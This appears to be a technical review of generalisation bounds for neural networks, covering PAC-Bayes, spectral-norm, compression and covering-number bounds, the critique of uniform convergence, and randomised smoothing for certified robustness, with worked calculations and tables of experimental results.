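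The task was to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images from the MNIST collection. Three of the seven networks had these results:

| Network | Parameters | Test error without noise | Test error with noise | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2.4 million | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
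| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

All six bounds for true labels were between 16.1% and 22.3%. Dziugaite and Roy believed these were the first explicit non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. In the largest network, the KL divergence is only 0.004 per parameter. The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones, although the same architecture can fit both.

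The bound is still about five times the measured error of the noisy network, and the noise roughly doubled the test error. The bound also applies to weights that the optimisation had moved away from the original solution. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) add in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* that a numerically optimised bound gives little insight into which properties of a network help it generalise.

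### A formula from spectral norms

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, derived a formula for a generalisation bound rather than a numerical value. They used weight noise only in the proof, and the bound applies to the ReLU network without noise.

The proof requires noise small enough that, in at least half of the draws, no score changes by γ/4 or more on any possible input. In these draws, the margin between two scores changes by less than γ/2. If the noise-free network misclassifies an input, each of these noisy networks therefore has a margin below γ/2 on that input. If one of these noisy networks has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the noise-free network has a margin below γ on it. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to these draws alone, with a margin threshold of γ/2, therefore bounds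 the error of the noise-free network. The drawback is that the training error now counts every example on which the noise-free network has a margin below γ.

How weak must the noise be? A change in one layer's weights passes through all the other layers, and each can stretch it by at most its spectral norm. If all d layers have width h and spectral norm β, and inputs have length at most B, the proof chooses

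σ = γ / (42 d B β^(d−1) √(h ln(4hd))).

For layers with unequal norms, it first rescales the weights to make them equal, which does not change what a ReLU network computes. Substituting σ into ‖w‖²/(2σ²) gives a bound on the gap of order

√( B²d²h ln(dh) · Π‖W_i‖² · Σ(‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²) / (γ²m) ),

where ‖W_i‖ is a layer's spectral norm and ‖W_i‖_F its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The product of squared spectral norms comes directly from 1/σ². With β = 2, each extra layer halves the permitted noise and so quadruples the cost. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) interprets the product as a global Lipschitz constant of the network.

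With four layers of width 250, β = 2 and B = γ = 1, the permitted noise level σ is only 0.000016. If each layer has a Frobenius norm of √250, the KL divergence is 1.9 × 10¹², and with 60,000 examples the complexity term is about 22,000. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds are much tighter. They also note that a covering-number bound published after their first draft is strictly better than theirs, so the main attraction of their result is its short proof.

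### Noise that fades in later layers

The spectral-norm proof assumes that every layer stretches the noise as much as it can. Arora and colleagues measured how noise travels through VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, after training on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, with a norm equal to 10% of that input's norm, and tracked the error through the layers above. The relative error shrank rapidly in the higher layers.

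A matrix damps noise in this way if it stretches the signal more than it stretches random directions. Arora and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of a matrix M at an input x as the average squared relative error in the output when each coordinate receives noise of scale ‖x‖. It equals

‖M‖_F²‖x‖²/‖Mx‖².

Suppose M has 250 inputs, doubles vectors along one direction and shrinks vectors along the other 249 to a tenth of their length. For a signal along the doubled direction, the sensitivity is (4 + 2.49)/4 = 1.6, compared with 250 for the identity matrix. The relative size of the noise therefore falls by a factor of √(250/1.6), or about 12, so 10% noise on the input becomes 0.8% on the output.

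A network that damps noise also tolerates errors in its weights, which makes it compressible. The compression algorithm draws k matrices of random signs before seeing the data. It then replaces a weight matrix A by an average of these matrices, each multiplied by its inner product with A. Anyone who has the random matrices can rebuild the approximation from the k inner products. The approximation error resembles Gaussian noise, so the later layers damp it, and a small k is enough. If the compressed network has q parameters with r possible values each, there are r^q possible networks, and this count bounds the generalisation gap by a constant times √(q ln r/m).

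The gains vary greatly between layers. Without constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth, the twelfth layer has 22,735 effective parameters in place of 2.4 million actual ones, but the sixth has 3.5 million in place of 590,000. The seven layers that the paper lists total 4.2 million effective parameters, down from 6.9 million. This is still far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the bound remains vacuous, though it is much tighter than the best of the older norm-based bounds, which was around 10¹⁵ for the same network.

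The measured properties track generalisation. Arora and colleagues trained AlexNet, a smaller convolutional network, once on the true CIFAR-10 labels and once on shuffled ones. Both versions fitted their training labels perfectly, but validation accuracy was 77.2% with the true labels and 9.9% with the shuffled ones. The layers of the network trained on true labels were less sensitive to noise. In VGG-19, the bound and the test error both kept falling after the training error had reached almost zero.

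This bound applies to the compressed network, not the original, which could behave differently on new inputs. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the bound to the original network.

### From the noisy network to the trained one

A PAC-Bayes bound has a similar limitation, since it covers the average error of noisy draws of the weights, while most users run the trained weights without noise. A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so Jensen's inequality does not guarantee that the loss at the average weights is at most the average loss.

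The spectral-norm proof solves the problem by requiring that most draws of the noise change every output only slightly, on all inputs at once. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) requires only that, for each input separately, most draws change the output little. This requirement is much weaker because the bad draws can differ from input to input. But one can check it only on the training inputs, and one cannot simply assume that it holds for new inputs when proving a generalisation bound.

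Their solution is to prove that tolerance to noise itself generalises, one layer at a time. They list conditions that make a ReLU network tolerant at a given input:

- the outputs of each hidden layer have a small norm;
- the derivatives of each layer with respect to earlier layers are small;
- no neuron's input is close to zero, so that noise does not switch any ReLU on or off.

If the conditions hold in the lower layers, noise barely changes the quantities in the next condition. A PAC-Bayes argument then shows that if this condition holds on the training data, it also holds on most new data, and the proof repeats this step for the next layer up. The final bound has no product of spectral norms.

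In experiments on MNIST with 40 neurons per layer, the new bound grew with the number of layers D like 1.57^D, compared with 2.15^D for the older bounds. But the new bound started much higher and was the smallest only at 28 layers, the greatest depth tested. The third condition makes it large, because the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest absolute value of any neuron's input over the whole training set. A network of that size has about a thousand neurons, and at least one of them is almost certain to have an input very close to zero for some training image. Nagarajan and Kolter calculate that ignoring the worst 5% of training images would lower the bound by orders of magnitude, but their proof does not allow this.

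In *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) use an exact equation instead of margins to move from the noisy network to the trained one. This adds exactly one term to the PAC-Bayes bound, the Jensen gap on new data minus the Jensen gap on the training data. The Jensen gap is the loss at the average weights minus the average loss under weight noise. If the loss and the network are smooth, the gap is at most a constant times σ², and the difference between the two gaps shrinks as the sample grows.

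Strong noise now has a cost even though nobody ever adds it to the network. Consider a linear classifier with one output, inputs of length at most 1, weights of norm 10 and a loss between 0 and 1 whose slope changes at a rate of at most 1. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the theorem for bounded losses gives these values:

| σ in the proof | Cost of removing the noise | PAC-Bayes term | Bound on the gap |
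|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.36 | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.023 | 0.19 |

The bounds are still too large for networks. Lemire Paquin and colleagues evaluated their bound on MNIST for networks with one smooth hidden layer, and it gave the trivial value of 1 at the true sample size. To compare it with an earlier margin bound, they assumed a sample of up to 10¹¹ examples. Their bound then grew more slowly with network width than the earlier one, but they calculated it from the largest values observed during training, whereas the theorem requires a maximum over all permitted weights.

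The theory also led to a regulariser that penalises the first and second derivatives of the network's scores with respect to its weights. In an eight-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096 images, it raised test accuracy from 78.8% to as much as 81.7%. The penalty helped when computed from the weights as they act after batch normalisation, or from weights rescaled to a norm of 1 in each layer, but brought no meaningful improvement when computed from the raw weights.

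Other recent work seeks useful guarantees for large trained networks exactly as they are, among them *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

### More noise in training than in use

In some applications the weight noise cannot be removed. Analogue chips, for example, store weights as physical conductances, which are never exact. In earlier work on such chips, networks were trained with the same amount of noise as was expected in use, but Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* for training with more noise than that.

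Their theorem has two steps. First, if the noise is weak and the trace of the Hessian of the true loss is positive, the expected loss on new data rises with σ, by the Taylor expansion above. The loss at the test noise σ_test is therefore at most the loss at any larger training noise σ_train. Second, a PAC-Bayes bound at σ_train bounds both losses. Raising σ_train increases the noisy training loss but lowers the complexity term. For k weights and a sample of size n, that term has the form √((k/4) ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ_train²)) / n).

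For a million weights whose vector has norm 10, with 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the complexity term is 0.40 at a noise scale of 0.05 and 0.29 at 0.07. If the chip's noise is 0.05, training at 0.07 gives a tighter guarantee as long as it raises the noisy training loss by less than 0.11. A tighter guarantee does not imply a lower error, so the case for stronger training noise rests on experiments.

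Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They scaled the noise with the largest weight in each filter, so that larger weights could not reduce its relative effect. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test noise | No training noise | Equal training noise | Best result with more noise | Training noise for that result |
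|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.64 | 77.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 75.82 | 76.26 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 70.43 | 71.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 59.39 | 61.36 | 0.08 |

Most of the benefit comes from training with noise at all. Training with more noise than the network meets at test time adds a negligible gain when the test noise is 0.02. The gain reaches two percentage points when the test noise is 0.07, where accuracy varied by almost three points between draws of the noise. Without test noise, the network trained without noise was most accurate, at 79.31%.

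A comparison on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, supports the theory more directly. The network trained at 0.08 had the worst noisy training results at every noise level tested but the best noisy test results. Its better test results must therefore come from a smaller generalisation gap.

Sharpness-aware minimisation sometimes outperformed random noise. It moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest and computes the update there. On CIFAR-100 it reached 79.12% accuracy at a test noise of 0.02, better than any network trained with random noise, but only 66.51% at 0.05. Jacobson and colleagues trace its weakness to early training, when large worst-case steps lead to regions where the gradient almost vanishes. Increasing the perturbation gradually from zero helped both methods, and at a test noise of 0.07 it raised the best result with random noise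 from 61.36% to 65.27%.

Simulations of two kinds of analogue memory followed the same pattern. On resistive memory, which has large errors, ordinary training gave 65.6% accuracy, sharpness-aware minimisation at most 68.4%, and random weight noise up to 74.3%. On a flash memory with errors about a tenth as large, sharpness-aware minimisation did best, with 80.8%, and random noise did slightly worse than ordinary training.

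## How tight the covering-number bounds are

On the MNIST handwritten digits, the covering-number bound for noisy networks is lower than four older bounds of the same kind, but still about 2,000 times larger than the generalisation gap it bounds. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani made this comparison in their 2022 paper. Its best-known result is that noise with a scale of 10⁻²⁴⁰ is enough to beat the older bounds. Noise that weak has no effect when the network runs on a computer, and counting the networks that a computer can store gives a smaller bound.

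### The MNIST experiments

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani trained fully connected networks on 59,000 images, with another 1,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The baseline is the earlier example network, with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 250 neurons each and ten outputs. They varied the depth from two to five hidden layers and the width from 64 to 1,500 neurons. Every neuron used a sigmoid shifted to lie between −1/2 and 1/2. They minimised the cross-entropy loss by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.3 and momentum of 0.9. The bounds used the ramp loss with γ = 0.1.

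The noise bound applies to the expected-output network, which was approximated by averaging 50 noisy runs at σ = 0.05. The noise on the final output then adds a standard error of 0.007 to each score, which is small compared with γ.

In a separate test, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani averaged 1,000 runs and raised σ from 0 to 0.5. Training and test accuracy hardly changed up to σ = 0.2, which is a fifth of a neuron's range. The gap between training and test error was 0.018 at σ = 0 and 0.013 at σ = 0.3. A difference of half a percentage point in one small experiment is weak evidence that noise improves generalisation, and they describe the experiments as preliminary and mostly a sanity check.

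### How many examples a bound needs

All five bounds are vacuous at 59,000 examples, so comparing their values directly is not very informative. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani instead compare how many examples each bound would need to stop being vacuous. They imagine copying the training set n times, which increases the number of examples without changing the training loss. A bound's NVAC is the number of examples at which the training loss plus the bound on the gap first falls to 1.

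To estimate it, they cover the losses at radius ε = (1 − training ramp loss)/10 and look for the smallest sample size M with

6 √(ln N(ε, M)/M) ≤ ε.

If the training loss is close to zero, ε is 0.1 and NVAC is about 3,600 times the logarithm of the covering number.

The noise bound had the lowest NVAC, followed by the Lipschitz, pseudo-dimension, spectral and norm-based bounds. The norm-based bound was so much worse than the others that the main plots omit it. Their axes run from about 10¹² to 10³³ examples when depth varies, and to 10²⁷ when width varies. With the norm-based bound included, the axis has to reach 10¹⁴⁷ when depth varies.

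For a more exact comparison, the values below are calculated from the paper's formulas. They assume a training loss near zero and V = 220, where V is the largest sum of absolute weights entering a neuron. The paper's figures for its widest network imply this value of V.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Noise, σ = 0.05 | Lipschitz | Pseudo-dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 64 | 59,000 | 7 × 10⁹ | 1 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10²⁰ |
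| 3 × 250 | 323,500 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10²² |
| 3 × 1,500 | 5.7 million | 9 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Depth affects the noise bound less. Going from two to five hidden layers of 250 neurons raises its NVAC from 3.4 × 10¹⁰ to 6.2 × 10¹⁰.

NVAC is useful for ranking bounds but greatly overstates how much data they need, because the estimate uses large constants and a coarse cover. With a cover of radius 0.01, the single-scale bound from the first section becomes non-vacuous for the baseline network at about 100 million examples instead of 43 billion. That is still 1,700 times the size of the training set. At 59,000 examples, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 37 on the gap, while the measured gap without noise was 0.018.

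With 59,000 examples, the single-scale bound is informative only if the logarithm of the covering number is below about 7,400, or 0.02 per weight. The noise bound gives around 30 per weight, and no change in σ can make up that difference.

### The parameter counts

The paper gives the network with three hidden layers of 1,500 neurons about 5 × 10⁹ parameters. The architecture implies far fewer:

784 × 1,500 + 1,500 × 1,500 + 1,500 × 1,500 + 1,500 × 10 = 5.69 million.

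Elsewhere the paper mentions "millions of parameters" in some of the wide networks and puts the number at about 3 × 10⁹, which is also several hundred times too high.

The mistake affects the interpretation of the results more than the ranking of the bounds. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani find it surprising that bounds based on norms are looser than bounds based on size even in networks with billions of weights. In the spectral bound for the widest network, the product of norms contributes about 10⁹ and the dependence on ε another 4 × 10⁴. The product of norms alone is smaller than the mistaken parameter count of 5 × 10⁹, but about 180 times larger than the true count. This makes the looseness of the spectral bound much less surprising.

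### What a noise scale of 10⁻²⁴⁰ means

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani plot NVAC against σ for the noise and Lipschitz bounds and report that σ ≈ 10⁻²⁴⁰ is enough to make the noise bound tighter than the Lipschitz bound. The plot can extend to such small σ because reducing σ tenfold adds only about a million to the logarithm of the covering number.

The formulas as printed give a different crossing point. With V = 220, the two bounds for the baseline network cross at about σ = 10⁻¹⁸⁸, and V would have to be around 60,000 for them to cross at 10⁻²⁴⁰. Correcting the proof of the one-layer cover, as described earlier, moves the crossing to about 10⁻¹⁴⁶.

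The Lipschitz bound's factor of ten for the ten outputs has a larger effect. If the bound used the single grid over all the weights mentioned earlier, with the same expression inside the logarithm, the crossing would be near 10⁻⁹. Most of the 240 orders of magnitude therefore come from this wasteful factor in the Lipschitz bound.

Noise this weak cannot regularise training, because the computation is the same with it as without it. In 32-bit arithmetic, 10⁻²⁴⁰ rounds to zero. A 64-bit number can represent it, but adding it to a neuron's output of 0.25 leaves the output unchanged, because neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 0.25 are about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ apart.

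The proof needs the noise because it allows weights to be real numbers of any size. Without noise, networks that amplify a signal some 10²⁴⁰ times could distinguish almost identical inputs, which would make the cover infinite. For a trained network with ordinary weights, averaging over the noise changes the outputs by less than 10⁻²³⁰, so the guarantee in effect applies to the noise-free network too. This is an advantage of tiny noise, since a bound at σ = 0.1 covers only the expected-output network.

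### Counting the networks a computer can store

If each weight takes 32 bits, the baseline architecture has at most 2^(32 × 323,500) different networks. This is a finite class, so the counting argument from the first section applies. The logarithm of the class size is

323,500 × 32 × ln 2 ≈ 7.2 million.

This is a calculation made here for comparison, not a result from the 2022 paper. At σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰, the terms containing σ in the noise bound add up to

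(196,000 + 2 × 127,500) × 240 × ln 10 ≈ 249 million,

which is about 35 times the whole count. Even at σ = 0.1, where the noise bound gave 7.8 million, the count is slightly lower.

By the NVAC formula, the count needs 2.6 × 10¹⁰ examples, compared with 4.3 × 10¹⁰ for the noise bound at σ = 0.05. But a finite class doesn't need a cover or a ramp loss, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the classification error. The bound then becomes non-vacuous at about 3.6 million examples. At 59,000 examples it limits the gap to 7.8, which is lower than 37 but still vacuous.

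The count doesn't require noise, bounded weights or a bounded activation function, so it covers ReLU networks. It also covers expected-output networks, because each setting of the weights gives exactly one expected-output function at a given σ.

Counting the possible settings of finite-precision weights also removes sequence length from the bound for recurrent networks. For a block with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, the natural logarithm of the class size is about 22,000, whether the network runs for 100 steps or a million. The noise bound for the same block was between 120,000 and 148,000. The count is consistent with the lower bound for noise-free recurrent networks, which grows with the number of steps T, because the proof of that lower bound relies on storing about T labels in the digits of a single weight, and a 32-bit weight can hold only 32.

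This simple count is therefore a fair test of whether a bound is informative for networks used in practice, and the noise bound fails this test when σ is very small.

### What the noise bound adds

The count depends on how many bits are used to store each weight. Using 64 bits per weight doubles the logarithm of the count to 14.4 million, although the network behaves almost exactly as before. At a fixed σ, the noise bound does not depend on this precision. It also applies to analogue hardware, whose weights have no fixed number of digits but whose signals really are noisy.

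The noise bound also holds for real-valued weights, which have infinitely many possible values and so can't be counted. Its composition rule can use a small cover for any part of the network, such as early layers with small norms, whereas counting bits includes all the bits in every part.

These advantages do not tighten the bound for an ordinary digital network with a fixed architecture. They are more useful for deciding which kinds of components one can safely combine.

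### Why the comparison leaves out the tightest bounds

A held-out test set gives a much better guarantee than any bound in the comparison. With 10,000 test images, the measured error of a fixed network is within 0.016 of its true error with 99% confidence. Even the 1,000 validation images would give a margin of 0.051 if nobody had used them to choose the network.

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani exclude this method because it first finds a good network and then checks it, so the guarantee does not explain why the first step succeeded. They apply the same reasoning to the PAC-Bayes bounds of Dziugaite and Roy and the compression bounds of Arora and colleagues. They think these bounds offer more insight than a test set, but do not fully explain where a suitable prior or a compressible network comes from. They leave out the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues because the spectral bound is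 always tighter.

Excluding two-step bounds is reasonable when comparing covers of whole classes, but it removes the bounds that come closest to being useful, including Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1% for a simpler MNIST task. A covering-number bound limits the gap between training and test error, but it does not explain the first step, in which gradient descent finds a network with low training error.

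### The case against uniform convergence

All five bounds rely on uniform convergence, so they hold for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that this approach has a more fundamental problem than large constants.

They first measured how existing bounds change with the number of training examples, m. They trained ReLU networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST, using one example per update, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to m. The bounds based on spectral norms therefore grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to less than a third of what it was, while these bounds rise more than sixfold. The bounds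 scaled better with m when the batches were larger.

The noise bound does not have this fault because it contains no norms. It shrinks roughly like 1/√m, and Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that older bounds based on the number of parameters do too. But it does not meet other criteria they set for an explanation of generalisation. It is not small at realistic sample sizes, and it grows with the width of the network, although wider networks often generalise better. It also gives the same limit on the generalisation gap for true labels as for random ones.

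Their second argument is a theorem about a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part that reveals the label and D coordinates of pure Gaussian noise, where D is much larger than m. This noise is part of the data and is unrelated to noise between layers. After one pass of gradient descent, the signal contributes 4 to the score of the correct label on every input. The classifier also memorises the noise in each training example, which adds about 32 to that example's score. The memorised noise is almost unrelated to the noise in a new input. With D = 1,000m, it shifts the new input's score by about 1, so the classifier is wrong on about 4 new inputs in 100,000.

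Suppose the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set is reversed. The signal still contributes 4, but the memorised noise contributes −32, so the score is about −28 and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed set is as likely as the original. A uniform bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky samples, but they must be the same samples for every classifier. It cannot exclude each classifier's own reversed set, so it has to allow a gap of nearly 1.

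The theorem holds even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces and that all have tiny test errors, so choosing a smaller class does not help.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons. They trained it to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

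### How far the objection reaches

The linear example requires many more weights than training examples. The noise bound is vacuous there because the log covering number is around 30 per weight. The bound becomes informative only when examples greatly outnumber weights, and the theorem does not apply in that range. The theorem therefore does not contradict the noise bound, but it shows that no better cover of the same class could make the bound useful for heavily overparameterised networks in general.

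Explicit regularisation might change this. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their results do not rule out uniform convergence for gradient descent with weight decay, for example, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats the caveat. Nagarajan and Kolter also suggest that earlier work may have obtained good bounds for compressed or randomised networks because compression and randomisation suppress the memorised noise. Strong noise between layers could conceivably do the same, but noise of scale 10⁻²⁴⁰ could not.

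The theorem also covers only two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be above or below the test error. On the reversed set, the training error is far above the test error, which does not weaken a guarantee about new data. But existing techniques prove two-sided bounds, and Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated as one-sided, also become nearly vacuous in their examples.

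*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the theorem is consistent with classical theory, which says that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability must hold for every data distribution, whereas the puzzle in deep learning concerns a particular algorithm on a particular distribution.

The most direct reply is *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, by Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019). They accept that the trained classifier in the linear example belongs to no fixed class with a tight two-sided bound, so they bound its error through a surrogate, a related classifier that does belong to such a class. In the linear example, deleting the memorised noise and keeping only the signal gives a surrogate that has few parameters and makes no errors. The original classifier disagrees with it only when the memorised noise outweighs the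 signal on a new input, which is rare. Uniform convergence bounds the surrogate's error, but the argument also needs a reason why the two classifiers agree on new data. In the linear example, that reason comes from the known distribution of the inputs, but nobody knows the distribution of real images.

Several recent papers look for tight bounds without covering a whole architecture. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) also uses surrogates, specifically ones whose error can be certified. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether it helps to account for rescalings that change a network's weights but not its function. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) considers the quality of the network's internal representations instead of its weights.

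## Choosing the noise scale

The covering-number bound gives little guidance on how much noise to add, because it depends only logarithmically on the noise scale σ. The noise scale matters much more for accuracy and for robustness, a network's ability to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. More noise makes a network less sensitive to small changes, including the ones it needs to detect.

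### One inequality, two effects

Suppose a change in the input moves the signal in one layer by a distance D, and Gaussian noise of scale σ then enters. If the network's output lies between 0 and 1, its expected value changes by at most

D/(2σ),

by the total variation bound and the data processing inequality. This holds whatever the later layers compute.

At σ = 0.2, a disturbance that moves the signal by 0.04 can change the expected output by at most 0.1. The same limit applies to inputs from different classes, so if their signals are 0.04 apart, later layers of any size cannot make their expected outputs differ by more than 0.1. For expected outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, the earlier layers must place the two signals at least 1.6σ apart, or 0.32. The exact Gaussian formula raises this minimum to 2.56σ, or 0.51.

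A good noise scale is large compared with the disturbances and small compared with the differences between classes. If disturbances move the signal by up to 0.1 and the classes are 5 apart, σ = 0.5 works well because a disturbance changes the expected output by at most 0.1, while a later layer can still distinguish the classes with about three errors in ten million draws. If the classes are only 0.3 apart, no σ meets both requirements, because noise that limits the effect of a disturbance to 0.1 also limits the difference in expected output between classes to 0.3. Larger weights in the earlier layers don't help if they stretch both distances equally, so training has to separate the classes without amplifying the disturbances.

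Low capacity does not imply robustness, although both arguments use the same inequality. In the capacity bounds, D is the distance between the signals that two networks produce on the same input. For robustness, D is the distance between the signals that one network produces on two inputs, and large weights can make it large. For example, if a sigmoid neuron has a weight of 1,000, moving its input from −0.005 to 0.005 moves its output from 0.007 to 0.993. This change in output is almost 5σ at σ = 0.2, so noise after the neuron gives almost no protection, even though the capacity bound allows such a weight.

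### Randomised smoothing

Researchers on robustness have used the same idea to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input, runs a classifier many times and returns the most frequent label, so it is a majority vote over noisy runs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the input can move before the vote changes. If the winning label has probability p, no change shorter than

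R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ. This distance R is the certified radius.

The D/(2σ) inequality guarantees that the vote stays the same as long as D/(2σ) is below p − 1/2, which for p = 0.99 allows a distance of 0.98σ. The radius R of Cohen and colleagues is larger, at 2.33σ, because their bound on the change in probability depends on the starting probability. The vote changes soonest when the classifier is a hard threshold perpendicular to the change in the input. Moving the input by D then lowers the probability of the winning label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ), which reaches 1/2 exactly when D = R. Because a threshold reaches this limit, no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

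*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general form for guarantees of this kind. Each one combines a measure of distance between the noise distributions before and after the change with a rule that converts p into the largest distance at which the vote is guaranteed to stay the same. For total variation distance, that largest distance is p − 1/2.

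Doubling σ doubles the radius only if p stays the same. At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. At σ = 0.5, p = 0.88 gives the same radius, so the radius shrinks if the stronger noise lowers p below 0.88.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A change of length 1 could take one pixel from black to white, or alter 100 pixels by a tenth of their range. With σ = 0.25, ordinary accuracy was 67% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

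Later systems do better by removing most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images, before classifying. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report these certified accuracies for such a system on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Noise scale σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
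| 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 or 1.0, chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The weaker noise does better at every radius up to 1.5, and the stronger noise does better at 2. The zero in the first row is due to both σ and the number of draws. Even if all 10,000 draws agree, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Reaching a radius of 2 at this σ would take about 218,000 draws, all in agreement.

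The last row shows Sun and colleagues' method. A second smoothed classifier picks the noise scale for each image, and the final radius is the smaller of the radius within which that choice cannot change and the radius of the classification. At every radius from 0.5 to 1.5, the method improved on an earlier system that also varied σ between images. On ImageNet, however, it is a compromise between the two fixed scales and does not beat the better one at any radius in the table, even though its classifier received extra training.

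The main alternative to smoothing is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant directly. If a two-class network outputs a score f(x), whose sign gives the label, and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, then no change to x shorter than |f(x)|/K can alter the label. This guarantee is certain and needs only one run of the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such a network with two billion parameters. It reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, which is 8 percentage points higher than earlier Lipschitz networks but less than half of the 52.4% that smoothing achieves in the table.

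### Noise on the input or between layers

The certified radius is a distance in the space where the noise is added. Noise on the input gives a distance between images, while noise on a hidden layer gives a distance between that layer's activations. Converting the hidden-layer distance into a distance between images requires a bound on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change in the input. If their Lipschitz constant is at most L, a hidden radius of R guarantees an input radius of R/L.

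For example, one sigmoid layer whose weight matrix has a spectral norm of 10 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.5, since the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. A guaranteed radius of 0.5 at the hidden layer then gives a guaranteed radius of 0.2 at the input. Hu and colleagues warn that when several layers come before the noise, the product of their Lipschitz constants can be a very loose bound. If the weights have no limit, no input radius is guaranteed. A robustness guarantee therefore still needs Lipschitz constants, even though noise between layers removes the need for them in the capacity bound.

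A network can use noise both on its input and between its layers, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues also covers random classifiers. They mention a related result for averages of outputs between 0 and 1, which applies to expected-output networks. With noise of scale σ on the input, an expected output of 0.9 stays above 1/2 for every change to the input of length less than 1.28σ.

### Width and tolerance

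The width of the MNIST network's layers helps explain why the network lost almost no accuracy at σ = 0.2. If all 250 neurons in a layer switch from 0 to 1, the signal moves by √250 = 15.8, which is 79 noise standard deviations. If only one neuron switches, the signal moves by 5 standard deviations.

The next layer can use the width to reduce noise by averaging. The mean of 250 noisy outputs has noise of scale 0.2/√250, or 0.013, but still moves by 1 when all the neurons switch from 0 to 1. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 errs in 0.6% of draws with one neuron, and practically never with the mean of 250 neurons that carry the same signal. Two real inputs will rarely differ in every neuron, but even if only 25 neurons switch, the mean of those 25 moves by 25 standard deviations of its noise.

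The number of pixels has the same effect at the input. Cohen and colleagues point out that an image of 224 × 224 pixels remains recognisable under stronger noise than the same image at 56 × 56. The larger image has 16 pixels for each pixel of the smaller one, and averaging each group of 16 cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter.

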